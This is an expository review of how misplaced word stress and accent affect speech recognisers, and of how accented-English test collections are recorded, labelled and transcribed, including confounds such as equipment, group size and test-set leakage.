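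### Which stress errors confuse listeners

The best evidence on which errors matter comes from human listeners, not machines. A 2021 study of vowel quality and stress shift in *Frontiers in Communication* tested mostly academic words of two to five syllables. The researchers predicted that a stress error would do more harm the more vowels it changed, and more harm if it moved stress to the right than to the left. Their ranking, which they called a hierarchy of error gravity, has six kinds of error: zero, one or two changed vowels, each with the stress moved left or right.

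One of the researchers recorded every word with both standard and shifted stress. The listeners were 69 American undergraduates, 38 of whom spoke English as a first language and 31 as a second. Each heard the words in isolation, half with standard stress and half with shifted stress. After each word, they decided whether the pronunciation was correct and then typed the word they thought the speaker had meant.

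First-language listeners rejected nearly every pronunciation with two changed vowels but often failed to notice a pure shift. Seven of the 38 accepted every pure leftward shift as correct, and another seven rejected only one. They rejected barely half of the pure rightward shifts. Listeners may accept leftward shifts more readily because they are used to hearing English speakers move stress to the left for contrast.

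In the typed answers, which bear more directly on recognition, both groups identified words with a pure shift as accurately as words with standard stress, whichever way the stress had moved. A leftward shift that changed one vowel did not measurably reduce accuracy either. Accuracy began to fall when a rightward shift changed one vowel, and both groups did worst with the errors ranked as most serious. Among second-language listeners, the number of changed vowels had a larger effect (partial eta squared = 0.37) than the direction of the shift (0.14).

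The researchers left most misspelled answers out of the analysis, including "mejestic" for "majesty", because they could not tell whether the listener had understood the word. Some of these were probably failures, so the true losses may be larger. All the errors also came from one speaker who made them deliberately, and real learners may shift stress less cleanly.

In other experiments reviewed in the same article, British listeners transcribed "UPset" as "absent" and "seCONdary" as "country", wrong words that fitted the stress they had heard. In another experiment, listeners' transcriptions kept the stress pattern of second-language speakers 90% of the time. About 90% of content words in spoken English begin with a stressed syllable, and listeners use this to find where words start. A misplaced stress can therefore make them divide a sentence in the wrong place.

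None of this shows that recognisers make the same errors, because they need not depend on the signals that people depend on.

### Stress inside the network

Older recognisers made no use of stress, according to Bentum, ten Bosch and Lentz (2024) in *The Processing of Stress in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Models*. Researchers use probing to test whether newer networks represent it. They freeze the network, take the numbers that one of its layers produces for a vowel or a word, and train a small classifier to predict the stressed syllable from those numbers. If the classifier succeeds on new recordings, that layer contains information about stress.

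Bentum and his colleagues looked for information about stress inside wav2vec 2.0, the network that transcribed "simple" as "simbol". Its early part analyses short stretches of sound, and its later layers combine information from the whole recording. A classifier using the early part's output detected stress about as well as one using standard acoustic measurements. The later layers gave better results, but accuracy fell when the researchers removed the surrounding sound, which suggests that the network represents a syllable's stress in relation to its neighbours. A classifier also had some success with a vowel that was missing from its training data, so it had learned more than a list of stressed vowels.

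In their 2025 study, Bentum and colleagues probed a larger version of the network in Dutch, English, German, Hungarian and Polish. Of the layers they sampled, the seventeenth of 24 gave the best results in all five languages. Classifiers trained on one language did markedly worse on the others. If learners mark English stress partly as they would in their first language, a network trained mostly on native English may represent their stress less well, though the study did not test this.

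de la Fuente and Jurafsky (2024), in *A layer-wise analysis of Mandarin and English suprasegmentals in SSL speech models*, probed a twelve-layer English version on recorded conversations and found stress most clearly in the eighth layer. When they probed a copy that had also learned to transcribe speech, its later layers contained more information about stress than before. English spelling does not mark stress, so this is surprising at first. Their explanation is that the copy had become better at identifying words, and a word's identity usually determines its stress.

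That explanation makes the probing results harder to interpret. For English, Bentum and colleagues took the correct stress from a dictionary, not from how each speaker pronounced the word. A classifier could therefore score well even if the network had only identified the word. Given a learner's "theraPY", the classifier might predict stress on the first syllable because "therapy" normally has it there.

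*Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using recordings in which a native speaker had marked the stressed syllable. The classifier's F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms, reached 0.88 in the eighth layer of wav2vec 2.0 but fell to 0.64 in the top two layers. The test had only 600 clips from ten speakers, less than five minutes of sound, and the network had not yet been trained to transcribe speech.

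A classifier's overall accuracy does not show which cues it uses. Allouche and colleagues trained a program to judge whether a two-syllable word was stressed on the first or second syllable. It was right 88% of the time on 25 pairs such as "PROtest" and "proTEST", where guessing would give 50%. But in five of the pairs, including "import" and "insult", both vowels stay full wherever the stress falls, and its average accuracy on those was no better than guessing. The program had learned to rely on vowel quality, probably because unstressed syllables had weak vowels in most of its training words. It was not a speech recogniser, but recognisers learn from similar recordings and may rely on the same cue.

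The last layer of Whisper's decoder seems to contain little information about stress unless the model is trained on it. Sohn, Dalawella and colleagues examined this layer in *Analyzing Whisper's Representation Learning of Prosodic Stress Patterns*, using eight pairs such as "INsert" and "inSERT", spoken by American students. On a scale from 0 (no separation between the two stress patterns) to 1 (complete separation), a minimally trained version scored 0.006 and a version trained on stress labels scored 0.200. The version trained on stress labels identified the right pattern 86.6% of the time, close to the 88.8% achieved by human coders.

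The noun and the verb "insert" are stressed differently but spelled the same, so Whisper could confuse them in training and still match an ordinary transcript. Sohn, Knutsen and Stromswold argue in *Prosody in the Age of AI* that Whisper's original training taught it to give the same text for many different stress patterns. This would partly help learners who misplace stress, because a recogniser that ignored length, loudness and pitch would write "therapy" whichever syllable they stressed. It would still have trouble with "maJESty", where the misplaced stress also changes the vowels.

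Recognisers may not ignore stress altogether. *Emphasis Sensitivity in Speech Representations* (2025) cites an experiment in which engineers added pitch-based signs of emphasis to an older recogniser and cut its word error rate on radio news by 11% relative to versions without them. Emphasis on a word differs from stress within it, but the result shows that such signals can help identify words. If a modern network has learned to use them, misplaced stress could cause it to misidentify words.

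### Detecting learners' stress errors

Software can find many of these errors when it is given the word the speaker intended. Korzekwa and colleagues built a detector for language lessons that uses the pitch, loudness and length of each sound, and the word's phonemes. They recorded 25 speakers, 23 of them Polish, each reading 200 words, and added recordings from existing collections. Five American linguists marked the stress in the learners' speech, and the researchers kept only the words on which at least four agreed.

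The test contained 2,108 words, 189 of them wrongly stressed. The detector found about 93 of these errors (49.2%) and missed about 96. It also raised around five false alarms, so 94.8% of the errors it reported were real. The researchers chose this threshold for comparison with earlier work, and a lower one would have found more errors but raised more false alarms.

An earlier version was less precise, at 87.9%, because it relied too much on the phonemes. In correctly stressed speech the phonemes largely predict the stress, so a program can do well in training without making much use of the sound. Korzekwa and colleagues corrected this by adding synthetic words with misplaced stress to the training data.

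Misplaced stress can be detected in a recording, at least for clear errors in words read from a list. Recognising the word is harder, because the recogniser is not given the intended word and has to choose between "majesty" and "majestic" from the same sound that contains the error.

### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have moved the stress within words, kept the vowels and consonants constant, and measured how well a recogniser transcribed the result. A few experiments have changed related features of speech.

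O'Connor Russell, Charuau and Harte (2026), in *The Role of Prosodic and Lexical Cues in Turn-Taking*, flattened the pitch and loudness of recorded conversations. Whisper's word error rate stayed below 20%, so it can do without much of the variation in pitch and loudness. But they left the vowels and their lengths unchanged, and they removed pitch and loudness cues rather than moving them to the wrong syllable, so the study did not test misplaced stress.

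*Covertly improving intelligibility with data-driven adaptations of speech timing* (2026) tests length separately. Changes in timing that helped second-language listeners tell similar words apart hardly improved Whisper's results, whereas stretching the whole sentence lowered its error rate on the test words by five percentage points, to 16.4%. Whisper evidently does not use length the way those listeners do, though the experiment concerned similar-sounding words, not stress.

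The closest experiment used compounds such as "greenhouse", which differs from "green house" in stress and timing. In *Prosody in the Age of AI*, Sohn and colleagues changed the pitch and loudness of each half of the compound and inserted short pauses. Moving the pitch of the halves in opposite directions lowered Whisper's accuracy by as much as 21.5%, because it began to transcribe the compounds as two words. However, they had first trained Whisper on this contrast, and the contrast concerns stress across a phrase, not within a single word.

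A direct test would use words such as "therapy", in which the stress can move without changing a vowel. A speech synthesiser would produce each word twice with the same vowels and consonants, raising the length, loudness and pitch of a different syllable each time. Both versions need the same processing, because an artificial sound in only one of them might itself cause recognition errors. Listeners should also check that the stress falls on the intended syllable. In the synthetic speech that Korzekwa and colleagues made, at least four out of five linguists heard the intended stress in only 81.5% of the words.

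A test of misplaced stress needs words that are spelled differently but sound nearly alike apart from the stress, such as "insight" and "incite". The noun and verb "insult" have the same correct transcript, so confusing them would never appear as an error. *Prosodic ABX* (2026) offers public recordings of English stress pairs that could supply some of the material.

The recogniser would transcribe each version on its own, in a neutral sentence such as "The word therapy is interesting", and in a sentence that makes the word easy to predict, such as "After the accident she needed months of physical therapy". Researchers should record the probability of the correct word as well as the transcript, because misplaced stress may lower the probability without changing the transcript. The test needs roughly 430 words in each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between error rates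 of 5% and 10%, or fewer if the analysis compares versions of the same word.

A second set of words, such as "majesty", would have its vowels changed along with the stress. If only this set produced extra errors, developers could treat misplaced stress as one more source of phoneme substitutions. If moving the stress without changing the vowels also produced errors, but only when the word stood alone, stress would matter mainly for names, short commands and other speech with little context. If errors persisted in the predictable sentences, training recordings would need to vary in stress as well as in vowels and consonants.

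## How accented speech is collected

Speakers differ in accent, voice, fluency and choice of words all at once, whereas a speech synthesiser can change one feature of a word and leave the rest alone. Anyone who records speakers to study accents has to decide which of these differences to hold constant, by choosing whom to record, what they say, what equipment to use and how many people represent each accent.

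Collections of accented English make these choices very differently. *Speech Accent Archive* (Weinberger, 2015) has every contributor read the same paragraph. *L2-ARCTIC* (Zhao, Sonsaat and colleagues) contains recordings of learners who each read unconnected sentences for about an hour. *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus*, or EdAcc (Sanabria, Bogoychev and colleagues, 2023), contains recordings of friends chatting on video calls. In *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (Beck, Beranek and colleagues, 2026), pairs of people act out customer-service calls in 14 accents. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) combines seven collections of African-accented English. The newest of the six is *A Nepali-Accented English Evaluation Dataset for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Dahal and Dahal, 2026).

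| Collection | Speakers | Amount of speech | What they say |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech Accent Archive | about 3,000 | about 26 seconds each | one set paragraph |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | 27.1 hours read, 26 minutes spontaneous | set sentences; a story told from pictures |
| EdAcc | pairs, in 61 conversations | almost 40 hours | free conversation, plus the archive's paragraph |
| AppTek | 156 | 128.6 hours | role-played service calls |
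| AfriSpeech-MultiBench | at least 859 | 79.2 hours | reading, conversation, parliamentary debate |
| Nepali set | 57 | 22 prompts each | 21 read prompts, one free answer |

### Whom to record

Beck and colleagues accepted only adults who were "native to the target locale", which meant at least the second generation of a family living there. This rule keeps recent arrivals out of the Australian group, so the group's error rate applies to people who grew up around Australian English. It also excludes everyone who immigrated as a child or an adult, many of whom use speech recognisers.

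The same rule selects different kinds of speaker in different places. Someone who qualifies for the Australian group has probably spoken English from infancy, while someone who qualifies for the Chinese group has probably learned it at school. Most of the South African group gave Zulu as their main native language and few spoke Afrikaans, so the "South African" error rate mainly describes Zulu speakers.

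Sanabria and colleagues sought a variety of accents, recruiting friends and co-workers first and then people on Fiverr, an online marketplace for small jobs. Each speaker listed the languages they had acquired before the age of five, when they started learning English, which languages they used at work and at home, and where they had lived for more than three years. The recordings cover more than 40 self-described accents and 51 first languages. The second-language speakers differed so much in how, where and for how long they had learned English that the researchers compared error rates only for first-language varieties and left second-language speakers for later work.

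Zhao and colleagues recruited students at Iowa State University, who had enough English to study in the United States, so beginners are missing. The students' scores still varied widely on TOEFL, a university admissions test of English marked out of 120. Among the first ten speakers, the two Koreans scored 114 and 110, and the two Mandarin speakers scored 80 and 86. If a recogniser does better on the Koreans than on the Mandarin speakers, the reason may be their accent or their greater command of English. The two Spanish speakers scored 70 and 110, so an average for "Spanish-accented English" would combine learners with very different levels of English.

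Volunteers who record themselves online tend to be young and comfortable with computers. Of Dahal and Dahal's 57 speakers, 45 were aged 18 to 30 and 31 worked in engineering or technology. Error rates might well be higher for older Nepalis with less schooling.

### What the speakers say

The paragraph in the Speech Accent Archive begins "Please call Stella" and continues with a shopping list that includes snow peas, blue cheese and a toy frog. Otter's "techs lab" and "stealer" came from this passage. Contributors look over the text for about a minute, ask about any words they don't know, and read it once. Because everyone reads the same words, differences between groups cannot come from vocabulary or grammar.

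The paragraph contains nearly every English sound, but some only once. The vowel of "boy", which wav2vec 2.0 often missed in Hindi speakers' readings, occurs only in "toy". Another thousand readers would improve the estimate for that one word but provide no evidence about "boy", "noise" or "appointment".

L2-ARCTIC has much wider coverage, with 1,132 sentences that include every English phoneme and 79.6% of the possible pairs of neighbouring sounds. CMU ARCTIC, an older collection, uses the same sentences. *In-Context Learning Boosts Speech Recognition via Human-like Adaptation to Speakers* (2025) describes it as about 18 hours of speech from 18 mostly American speakers. Researchers can therefore compare learners with Americans on identical text, although different teams made the two sets of recordings.

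Reading aloud removes much of what makes learners' speech difficult to recognise. A linguist sat with each L2-ARCTIC speaker and asked them to repeat any sentence where they hesitated noticeably or departed from the text. The team then cut out the remaining repetitions and false starts. The recordings therefore suit the collection's original purposes, converting one voice or accent into another and detecting mispronunciations, better than they suit a test of everyday dictation.

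Twenty-two of the 24 speakers also told a story from a series of pictures about a mix-up with suitcases. Texas A&M University reports about seven seconds of speech for every second of silence in the readings, but only 2.3 in the stories. It also reports that annotators marked a substitution in about 18% of the sounds in the stories, against roughly 12% in the readings. The two parts had different annotators, who may not have been equally strict, but the higher rate in the stories fits the usual observation that people pronounce words more carefully when they read. The stories last little more than a minute each, so they allow only rough comparisons.

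For *LearnerVoice*, Kim, Myung and colleagues (2024) collected much more spontaneous speech, 50 hours from 58 Korean learners in online lessons with English tutors. The table compares it with American telephone conversations from Switchboard and audiobooks from LibriSpeech.

| | Korean learners, lessons | Americans, phone calls | LibriSpeech, reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fillers such as "um", per 100 words | 13.6 | 7.7 | 0.0 |
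| Repetitions and self-corrections, per 100 words | 12.7 | 11.8 | 4.0 |
| Grammatical errors, per 100 clauses | 47.7 | 20.0 | 28.0 |

The learners used almost twice as many fillers as the Americans on the phone and made more than twice as many grammatical errors. A reading test removes these features from both groups' speech, but more of them from the learners', so it probably understates how much worse a recogniser does on learners in conversation.

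Kim and colleagues had annotators find the cause of each of 4,139 errors that a small version of Whisper made on 16 of the lessons. The annotators linked 54.2% of the errors to fillers, self-corrections or learner grammar. When one learner said "I seems to be affected", for example, Whisper wrote "I seem to be affected". A person dictating an email may welcome that correction, but a language examiner needs the original. Fillers accounted for the largest share, and many of those errors would disappear if words like "um" were deleted before counting, as Srivastav and colleagues do. The 54.2% therefore overstates the effect on error rates in public rankings.

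Reading aloud can also make a test harder. In conversation, a learner who cannot pronounce "thoroughly" can say "carefully", but a reader has to attempt the word on the page.

Unlike a set text, free conversation lets speakers choose their own words, so one pair may talk about harder subjects than another. Sanabria and colleagues suggested topics such as hobbies and had friends record themselves so that they would be less self-conscious. They also had everyone read the "Stella" paragraph first, so researchers can compare each person's reading with their conversation and with other speakers' readings.

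Role play falls between reading and free conversation. Beck and colleagues had speakers agree on a scenario in one of sixteen fields, such as banking or travel, and then improvise for 5 to 15 minutes. The calls contain many names, dates and account numbers that are hard to recognise, and speakers with different accents cover similar subjects. But somebody pretending to work for an insurer may not know the terms a real agent would use.

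### Microphones and rooms

L2-ARCTIC's speakers all recorded their readings in a quiet room at Iowa State, with the same model of microphone 20 centimetres away, so differences between speakers have little to do with equipment. But the recordings cannot be used to test how well a recogniser handles an accent over a cheap phone in a kitchen, and only people who could get to Iowa took part.

Remote recording reaches more people but gives up control over recording conditions. The Speech Accent Archive specifies a quiet room and a distance of eight to ten inches from the microphone, and researchers who contribute from elsewhere must state what recorder they used. Even so, *Connecting the Dots*, by Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, counts 3,038 recordings in the archive and notes that their quality and procedure vary. If most of the Turkish recordings came from one contributor with a poor microphone,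 the poor audio would raise the recogniser's error rate for Turkish accents.

*The Accented English Speech Recognition Challenge 2020* (2021) describes an attempt to narrow the range of equipment. The organisers used Android phones and iPhones to record people reading aloud in fairly quiet rooms, and provided 20 hours of training speech for each of eight accents. They treated everyone recorded in a country as having one accent, so any difference in rooms or phones between countries would also count as a difference in accent.

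Of AppTek's call recordings, 53% came from laptops, 42% from phones and 5% from tablets. About four in five were made in quiet homes. Each speaker has a separate audio channel, so researchers can score one person at a time. EdAcc's video software saved both speakers on a single channel, so Sanabria and colleagues could calculate only one word error rate per conversation. To compare varieties, they had to drop every conversation between friends who spoke different ones.

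Dahal and Dahal let people record on their own devices, then listened to three random recordings from each speaker. They rated 29 speakers' recordings as clean, 24 as slightly noisy and four as worse. With these ratings, a researcher can repeat a test on the clean recordings alone and see whether the error rate falls.

### How many people per accent

L2-ARCTIC has four speakers for each first language. Two groups of four may differ for reasons unrelated to accent, such as mumbling, a cold or a habit of breaking off mid-word. Recording each speaker for ten more hours would measure those four people more precisely but add no information about anyone else with the same first language.

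In *Investigating the effect of spontaneous speech features on by-speaker automatic speech recognition*, Wormald and Harrington (2026) calculated a separate word error rate for each of the thirteen men from Bradford and Leicester. The rates ranged from 3.06% to 32.39%, even though the recording conditions were much the same for all the men.

CrisperWhisper did better on the nine men of Punjabi background than on the four from white British families. All nine had error rates of about 8.5% or less. Of the other four, one was also in that range, two had rates of a little over 14%, and one, whom the researchers call Matthew, had a rate of 32.39%. The four average roughly 17%, or roughly 12% without Matthew.

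Matthew spoke fast, articulated loosely and often broke off mid-word. Wormald and Harrington think these habits explain much of his result. They attribute a high error rate mainly to regional accent for only one man, a speaker from Bradford who shortened "the" and used local vowels. A researcher who saw only the group averages might have concluded that CrisperWhisper handles Punjabi-influenced English better than white British English, but the difference between the groups depended on three individuals.

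AppTek has 10 to 16 speakers per accent, so any one speaker affects the results less than in a smaller group, but groups of that size can still differ in age and sex. All 11 of its Chinese speakers are 30 or younger, while none of the 10 from the American South is under 30. Nine of the 10 British speakers are women, compared with four of the 10 Irish speakers. Metzger and colleagues kept only the accents in the Speech Accent Archive that had at least 20 speakers.

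The comparison group also needs enough people. L2-ARCTIC's picture stories include no native speaker, so a member of Metzger's team recorded a single version as the American baseline. Any gap measured against that recording depends partly on how one person tells a story. Suitable material is scarce. The team considered 39 collections and used four. Many of the others had no accent labels or no native speakers for comparison.

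### When a change of collection looks like an accent

Researchers often test a recogniser on a new accented collection and compare the result with its published error rate on LibriSpeech. Dahal and Dahal did this for four recognisers.

| Recogniser | Nepali set | LibriSpeech, "clean" part | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper Large | 38.15% | 3.00% | 35 |
| Conformer Large | 38.30% | 2.20% | 36 |
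| Conformer Small | 46.00% | 3.70% | 42 |
| Whisper Small | 55.00% | 3.43% | 52 |

Dahal and Dahal warn against attributing all of the 35-percentage-point gap in Whisper Large's error rate between Nepali-accented speech and LibriSpeech to accent. The Nepali speakers used their own devices, and ten of their 22 prompts contained specialist vocabulary from fields such as science and health. A Google model rather than a person wrote the reference transcripts for the spontaneous answers. The LibriSpeech figures come from the developers' own descriptions of their systems, which may have used different scoring rules. No native speakers read the same prompts on similar equipment, so nobody can tell how many of the 35 points come from the accent.

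AppTek's calls do include Americans, which makes it possible to estimate how much a change of collection matters. Version 2 of Parakeet has a word error rate of 1.7% on LibriSpeech, according to Ashungafac and colleagues, and 9.9% on AppTek's Indian calls, according to Beck and colleagues. Only part of this gap of 8.2 percentage points is likely to be due to accent, because Parakeet's error rate is already 6.2% when speakers of general American English make the same kind of call. The switch from audiobooks to improvised conversation probably explains the 4.5 points between LibriSpeech and the American calls. The other 3.7 points are the difference between the Indian and American callers, who also differ in age. Ten of the 13 Indians are 30 or younger, compared with six of the 14 Americans.

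Whisper's word error rate was 19.7% on EdAcc's test conversations and 2.7% on LibriSpeech, but the 17-point difference reflects conversational speech, overlapping voices and video-call audio as well as accent.

A benchmark that combines several collections can have this problem within its own results. AfriSpeech-MultiBench reports error rates both by country and by domain, such as medicine, finance or law. Its "legal" speech is noisy parliamentary debate from Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. The results for those four countries mix the debates with read sentences, lists of names and other material, while the results for other countries include no debates. The table gives the word error rates of two recognisers.

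| Country or region | Parliamentary speech included | GPT-4o Transcribe | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | yes | 60.4% | 27.2% |
| South Africa | yes | 60.4% | 19.9% |
| Kenya | yes | 58.4% | 16.7% |
| Nigeria | yes | 40.0% | 26.5% |
| North Africa | no | 22.4% | 20.7% |
| Rwanda | no | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Uganda | no | 15.2% | 16.2% |

GPT-4o Transcribe, an OpenAI system, did well on Ugandan speakers and very badly on Kenyan ones, and the most likely main cause is something in the parliamentary recordings, perhaps the noise or the overlapping voices. Its error rate on those recordings alone was 64.4%, against 20.0% for Whisper, and it did badly in exactly the four countries that supplied them. Whisper's results show no such split between those four countries and the others.

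Ashungafac and colleagues work for Intron, a company that sells speech recognition, and Intron's system had the lowest average error rate across the countries, at 13.9%. They tested on recordings held out from training, but Intron also produced several of the source collections, so its system may have benefited from familiar kinds of prompts and recording conditions as well as familiar accents. The call-centre recordings are private, so outsiders cannot check that part of the result.

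### Consent and pay

Sanabria and colleagues paid speakers £10 for every 15 minutes of conversation. The speakers signed a consent form after the conversation, when they knew what the recording contained, and then received their money. The researchers checked each conversation for sensitive information about the speakers or anyone else. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Beck and colleagues report what they paid, so it is hard to tell whether pay influenced who took part.

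Contributors to the Speech Accent Archive agree to a standard letter for research participants. Kim and colleagues took their recordings from lessons that customers were already having, and told them that the lessons might become public. Consent can also limit the sample. The thirteen men Wormald and Harrington studied come from a larger collection, and all had agreed to let later researchers use their recordings.

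A voice can identify a person even without a name. Dahal and Dahal collected no names but asked for age group, occupation, ethnicity and home district. Only one of their speakers was Dalit and one was Newar, so an acquaintance might recognise either of them from a few such details. AppTek's speakers used invented names and account details in their calls.

### Public recordings and training data

A recogniser may do well on a test because its developers trained it on the same recordings. George Mason University's *Download* page offers the Speech Accent Archive's audio and transcripts to anyone, and the university's *Speech Accent Archive Refresh* lists engineers who train speech recognisers among the archive's users. Developers often do not publish a full list of their training data, so a good score on the archive's "Stella" paragraph could partly reflect training on the archive.

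The text of a test set can also leak into training without the recordings, because many newer recognisers contain a language model trained on large amounts of web text. Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, searched the Pile, a widely used collection of such text. They found the source text of 6,873 of LibriSpeech's 11,126 development and test sentences, or 62%. For Common Voice, in which volunteers read sentences aloud, they found 32%. L2-ARCTIC's sentences, like LibriSpeech's, come from out-of-copyright books on Project Gutenberg, so language models have probably been trained on many of them.

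To measure the effect, Tseng and colleagues trained pairs of language models that differed only in whether their training text included books containing LibriSpeech test sentences, then built a recogniser on each. The recognisers whose language models were trained on those books gave the test sentences a higher probability, but their error rates changed little. On the leaked sentences, the word error rate fell from 3.94% to 3.50% in the "clean" test and rose from 6.85% to 6.97% in the harder one. The experiment leaked only text, and training on the test audio itself would probably have a larger effect.

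Earnings-22 uses company calls that were already online, so recognisers may have trained on them. Beck and colleagues instead commissioned new recordings, none of which had been public before. But AppTek's calls have been free to download since their release, so each new generation of recognisers is more likely to have trained on them. Keeping a test set private protects it for longer but makes the results harder for others to check.

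Test recordings that leak into a recogniser's training data can distort the measured accent gap. The gap looks smaller than it would for new speakers with the same accents if the recogniser has trained on the accented recordings, and larger if it has trained only on the native recordings used for comparison.

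## How accents are labelled and accented speech is transcribed

To calculate an accent gap, researchers need a group label for each speaker and a reference transcript of their speech. The rules for making both differ between collections, and changing them can widen or narrow the measured gap even if the recogniser stays the same.

### One speaker under seven schemes

Tolu, an invented speaker, was born and raised in Lagos, where she spoke English and Yoruba from early childhood. She now lives in Manchester and is finance director of a company headquartered in Hamburg.

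| Basis of the label | Tolu's label | Who shares it |
|---|---|---|
| First language, one answer allowed | English or Yoruba | Texans and Londoners, or Yoruba speakers who learned English at school |
| Country of birth | Nigeria | Hausa and Igbo speakers, whenever they learned English |
| Country of residence | United Kingdom | Glaswegians, and people who arrived last month |
| Her own description | perhaps "Nigerian", "Lagos" or "educated Nigerian" | few other speakers, or none |
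| Company headquarters | Germany | her German colleagues |
| A listener's judgement | "Nigerian", "African" or "foreign" | anyone who sounds similar to that listener |
| A classifier | the nearest accent on the program's list | anyone the program confuses with her |

A first-language label suits people who grew up with one language and learned English later. Tolu has two first languages, so a form with room for only one leaves the other out. The label can also be wrong. Zhao and colleagues note that some of the "Hindi" speakers in L2-ARCTIC may have grown up with another Indian language and learned Hindi as a second language.

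A country label is easy to collect but doesn't show which languages a person speaks or when they learned English. For migrants, the label also depends on whether the form records country of birth or country of residence. Tolu would fit none of AppTek's 14 groups, because there is no Nigerian group and the British group requires at least a second-generation family.

### Company headquarters in Earnings-22

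For *Earnings-22*, Del Rio, Ha and colleagues (2022) collected 119 hours of recordings from 125 calls in which companies discuss their results with investors. They judged that labelling each speaker's accent properly would take language experts and a way to settle the experts' disagreements, so they instead labelled each call with the country where the company has its headquarters and sorted the 27 countries into seven regions.

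| Region | Countries | Calls | Difference from "English" (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Australia, Canada, South Africa, UK, US | 26 | – |
| Asian | China, India, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Turkey | 28 | 0.004 |
| Other Romance | France, Greece, Italy | 13 | 0.012 |
| Spanish/Portuguese | Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Portugal, Spain | 31 | 0.035 |
| Slavic | Poland, Russia | 10 | 0.148 |
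| African | Ghana, Nigeria | 5 | 0.264 |
| Germanic | Denmark, Germany, Sweden | 12 | 0.928 |

The regions mix language family with geography. Greece is in the same region as France and Italy because their languages have long been in contact, although Greek is not a Romance language. South Africa is in the English region because earlier linguists had found South African English closer to British English than to Ghanaian or Nigerian English. That description fits some South Africans much better than the Zulu speakers who make up most of AppTek's South African group.

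Del Rio and colleagues do not report checking the labels against the voices in their own calls. They relied partly on an earlier check by the makers of SPGISpeech, an older collection of financial calls, who had listened to a random sample and found that headquarters seemed to match accent. Del Rio and colleagues also tested whether error rates differed between regions. For each region, they pooled its calls with the English ones and split the pool at random 100,000 times. The p-value in the table is the proportion of splits that gave a difference in word error rate (WER) as large as the real one.

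Three regions differed reliably from the English region, and Del Rio and colleagues took this as support for the grouping. The support is weak, because worse phone lines or more unfamiliar company names would produce the same result. With only five African calls, the test could also miss a large difference. Beck and colleagues object that the speakers on a call may not come from the company's country and may differ among themselves.

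Tolu's speech would count as "Germanic", the region whose error rate was hardest to distinguish from the English region's. If she moved to a firm in Johannesburg, her speech would count as "English".

### How Common Voice contributors describe themselves

Until 2022, contributors to Mozilla's Common Voice project who wanted to state an accent had to pick one from a list. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers*, a 2025 paper on language identification, used an early release with a single "African" accent, a label that would cover both Kenyans and Egyptians. Mozilla then let contributors describe their accents in their own words. It told them that an accent is the way a person pronounces words and can be shaped by where they have lived and what other languages they speak.

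*Common Voice and Accent Choice* (Reid and Williams, 2023) studied the 14,822 accent entries in version 11 of the English collection. Reid and Williams merged different wordings of the same accent, including about ten for "Midwestern United States", and split compound answers. For example, they split "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" into a place, a named accent (Received Pronunciation, the prestige accent of England) and a degree of strength. This left 164 distinct descriptions, 16 from the list and 148 from contributors.

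About two-thirds of the descriptions named a place: 44 regions within a country, 42 countries, 15 larger areas such as "Eastern European", 10 cities and one other. Another 13 mentioned first language or fluency, 12 described social style, such as "academic" or "educated", and 10 described how strong the accent was. Seven described the voice itself, using words such as "sultry" and "sassy". Eight people wrote that they were non-native speakers. Reid and Williams take such answers as a sign that contributors treat native speech as the default, which needs no label.

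Self-description preserves details that a list would lose, but it produces groups too small to score. Only 17 people gave "Midwestern United States", one of the more frequent free-text answers. Researchers have to combine the answers afterwards, and they might not all do it the same way. The language-identification paper reports 35 second-language groups that its researchers put together by hand for EdAcc, whose speakers also described their own accents. Reid and Williams add that nobody checks the accents given in Common Voice and that the list probably influences what people write.

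### Listeners, classifiers and RW-Voice-EQ Bench

Beck and colleagues had speakers name their own accents, and reviewers then checked sample recordings. A check like this can catch an implausible label, but listeners are less reliable when they have to identify an accent from the voice alone. *Accent Vector* (2026) reports that listeners in a test of synthetic accented English most often confused German, French and Spanish accents. Real voices may be easier to place, but the result also depends on who is listening. For example, a Nigerian might recognise a Yoruba accent in Tolu's English that a Canadian would label only as "African".

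In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini model to sort speech from online videos into 23 accents, then chose ten clips of each, about an hour in total. At least three people reviewed each clip's accent label and machine-made transcript, and the team settled their disagreements. This review could correct wrong labels on the chosen clips, but it could not add speakers whose accents Gemini had missed. If Gemini identifies a Nigerian accent only when it is strong, the test will contain mostly strong Nigerian accents and make recognisers look worse on Nigerian English than they are.

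The benchmark groups the same 23 accents in three ways:

| Grouping | Categories | Where Tolu falls |
|---|---|---|
| Kachru's three circles | native, second-language, foreign | second-language |
| Two-way split by nativeness | native, non-native | presumably non-native |
| American standard | Standard American, all others | others, with Londoners |

The linguist Braj Kachru grouped countries into circles by the role English plays in them, regardless of when individual speakers learned it. Nigeria is therefore in the second-language circle with India and the Philippines, even though Tolu has spoken English since infancy.

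In the native/non-native split, word error rates were higher for non-native speakers by 2.15 percentage points (ElevenLabs Scribe) to 8.04 points (AssemblyAI Universal-3 Pro). In the three-way split, the ten best systems had error rates of 4.38–6.96% on native accents and 6.58–12.96% on the second-language group, where many systems had their highest error rates. Merging that group with foreign learners would hide this. Ayllon and colleagues found the American split the least informative, because it combines native accents that recognisers handle well with non-native ones that they don't. Each accent has only about two and a half minutes of speech, so the benchmark can compare broad groups but provides little information about Nigerian English alone.

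### Proficiency and strength of accent

None of these schemes distinguishes a beginner from someone who has worked in English for thirty years. L2-ARCTIC's TOEFL scores are one measure of proficiency, but the exam also covers reading, listening and writing. The first two Hindi speakers scored 91 and 99, well below the first two Koreans. Yet *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English* (McGuire, 2025), which tested five recognisers on sentences read by all 24 speakers, reports an average error rate of about 3% for the Hindi group and about 5% for the Korean group. With four people in each group, this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that a recogniser's accuracy depends on how closely the speech resembles its training data rather than on how much English the speaker knows.

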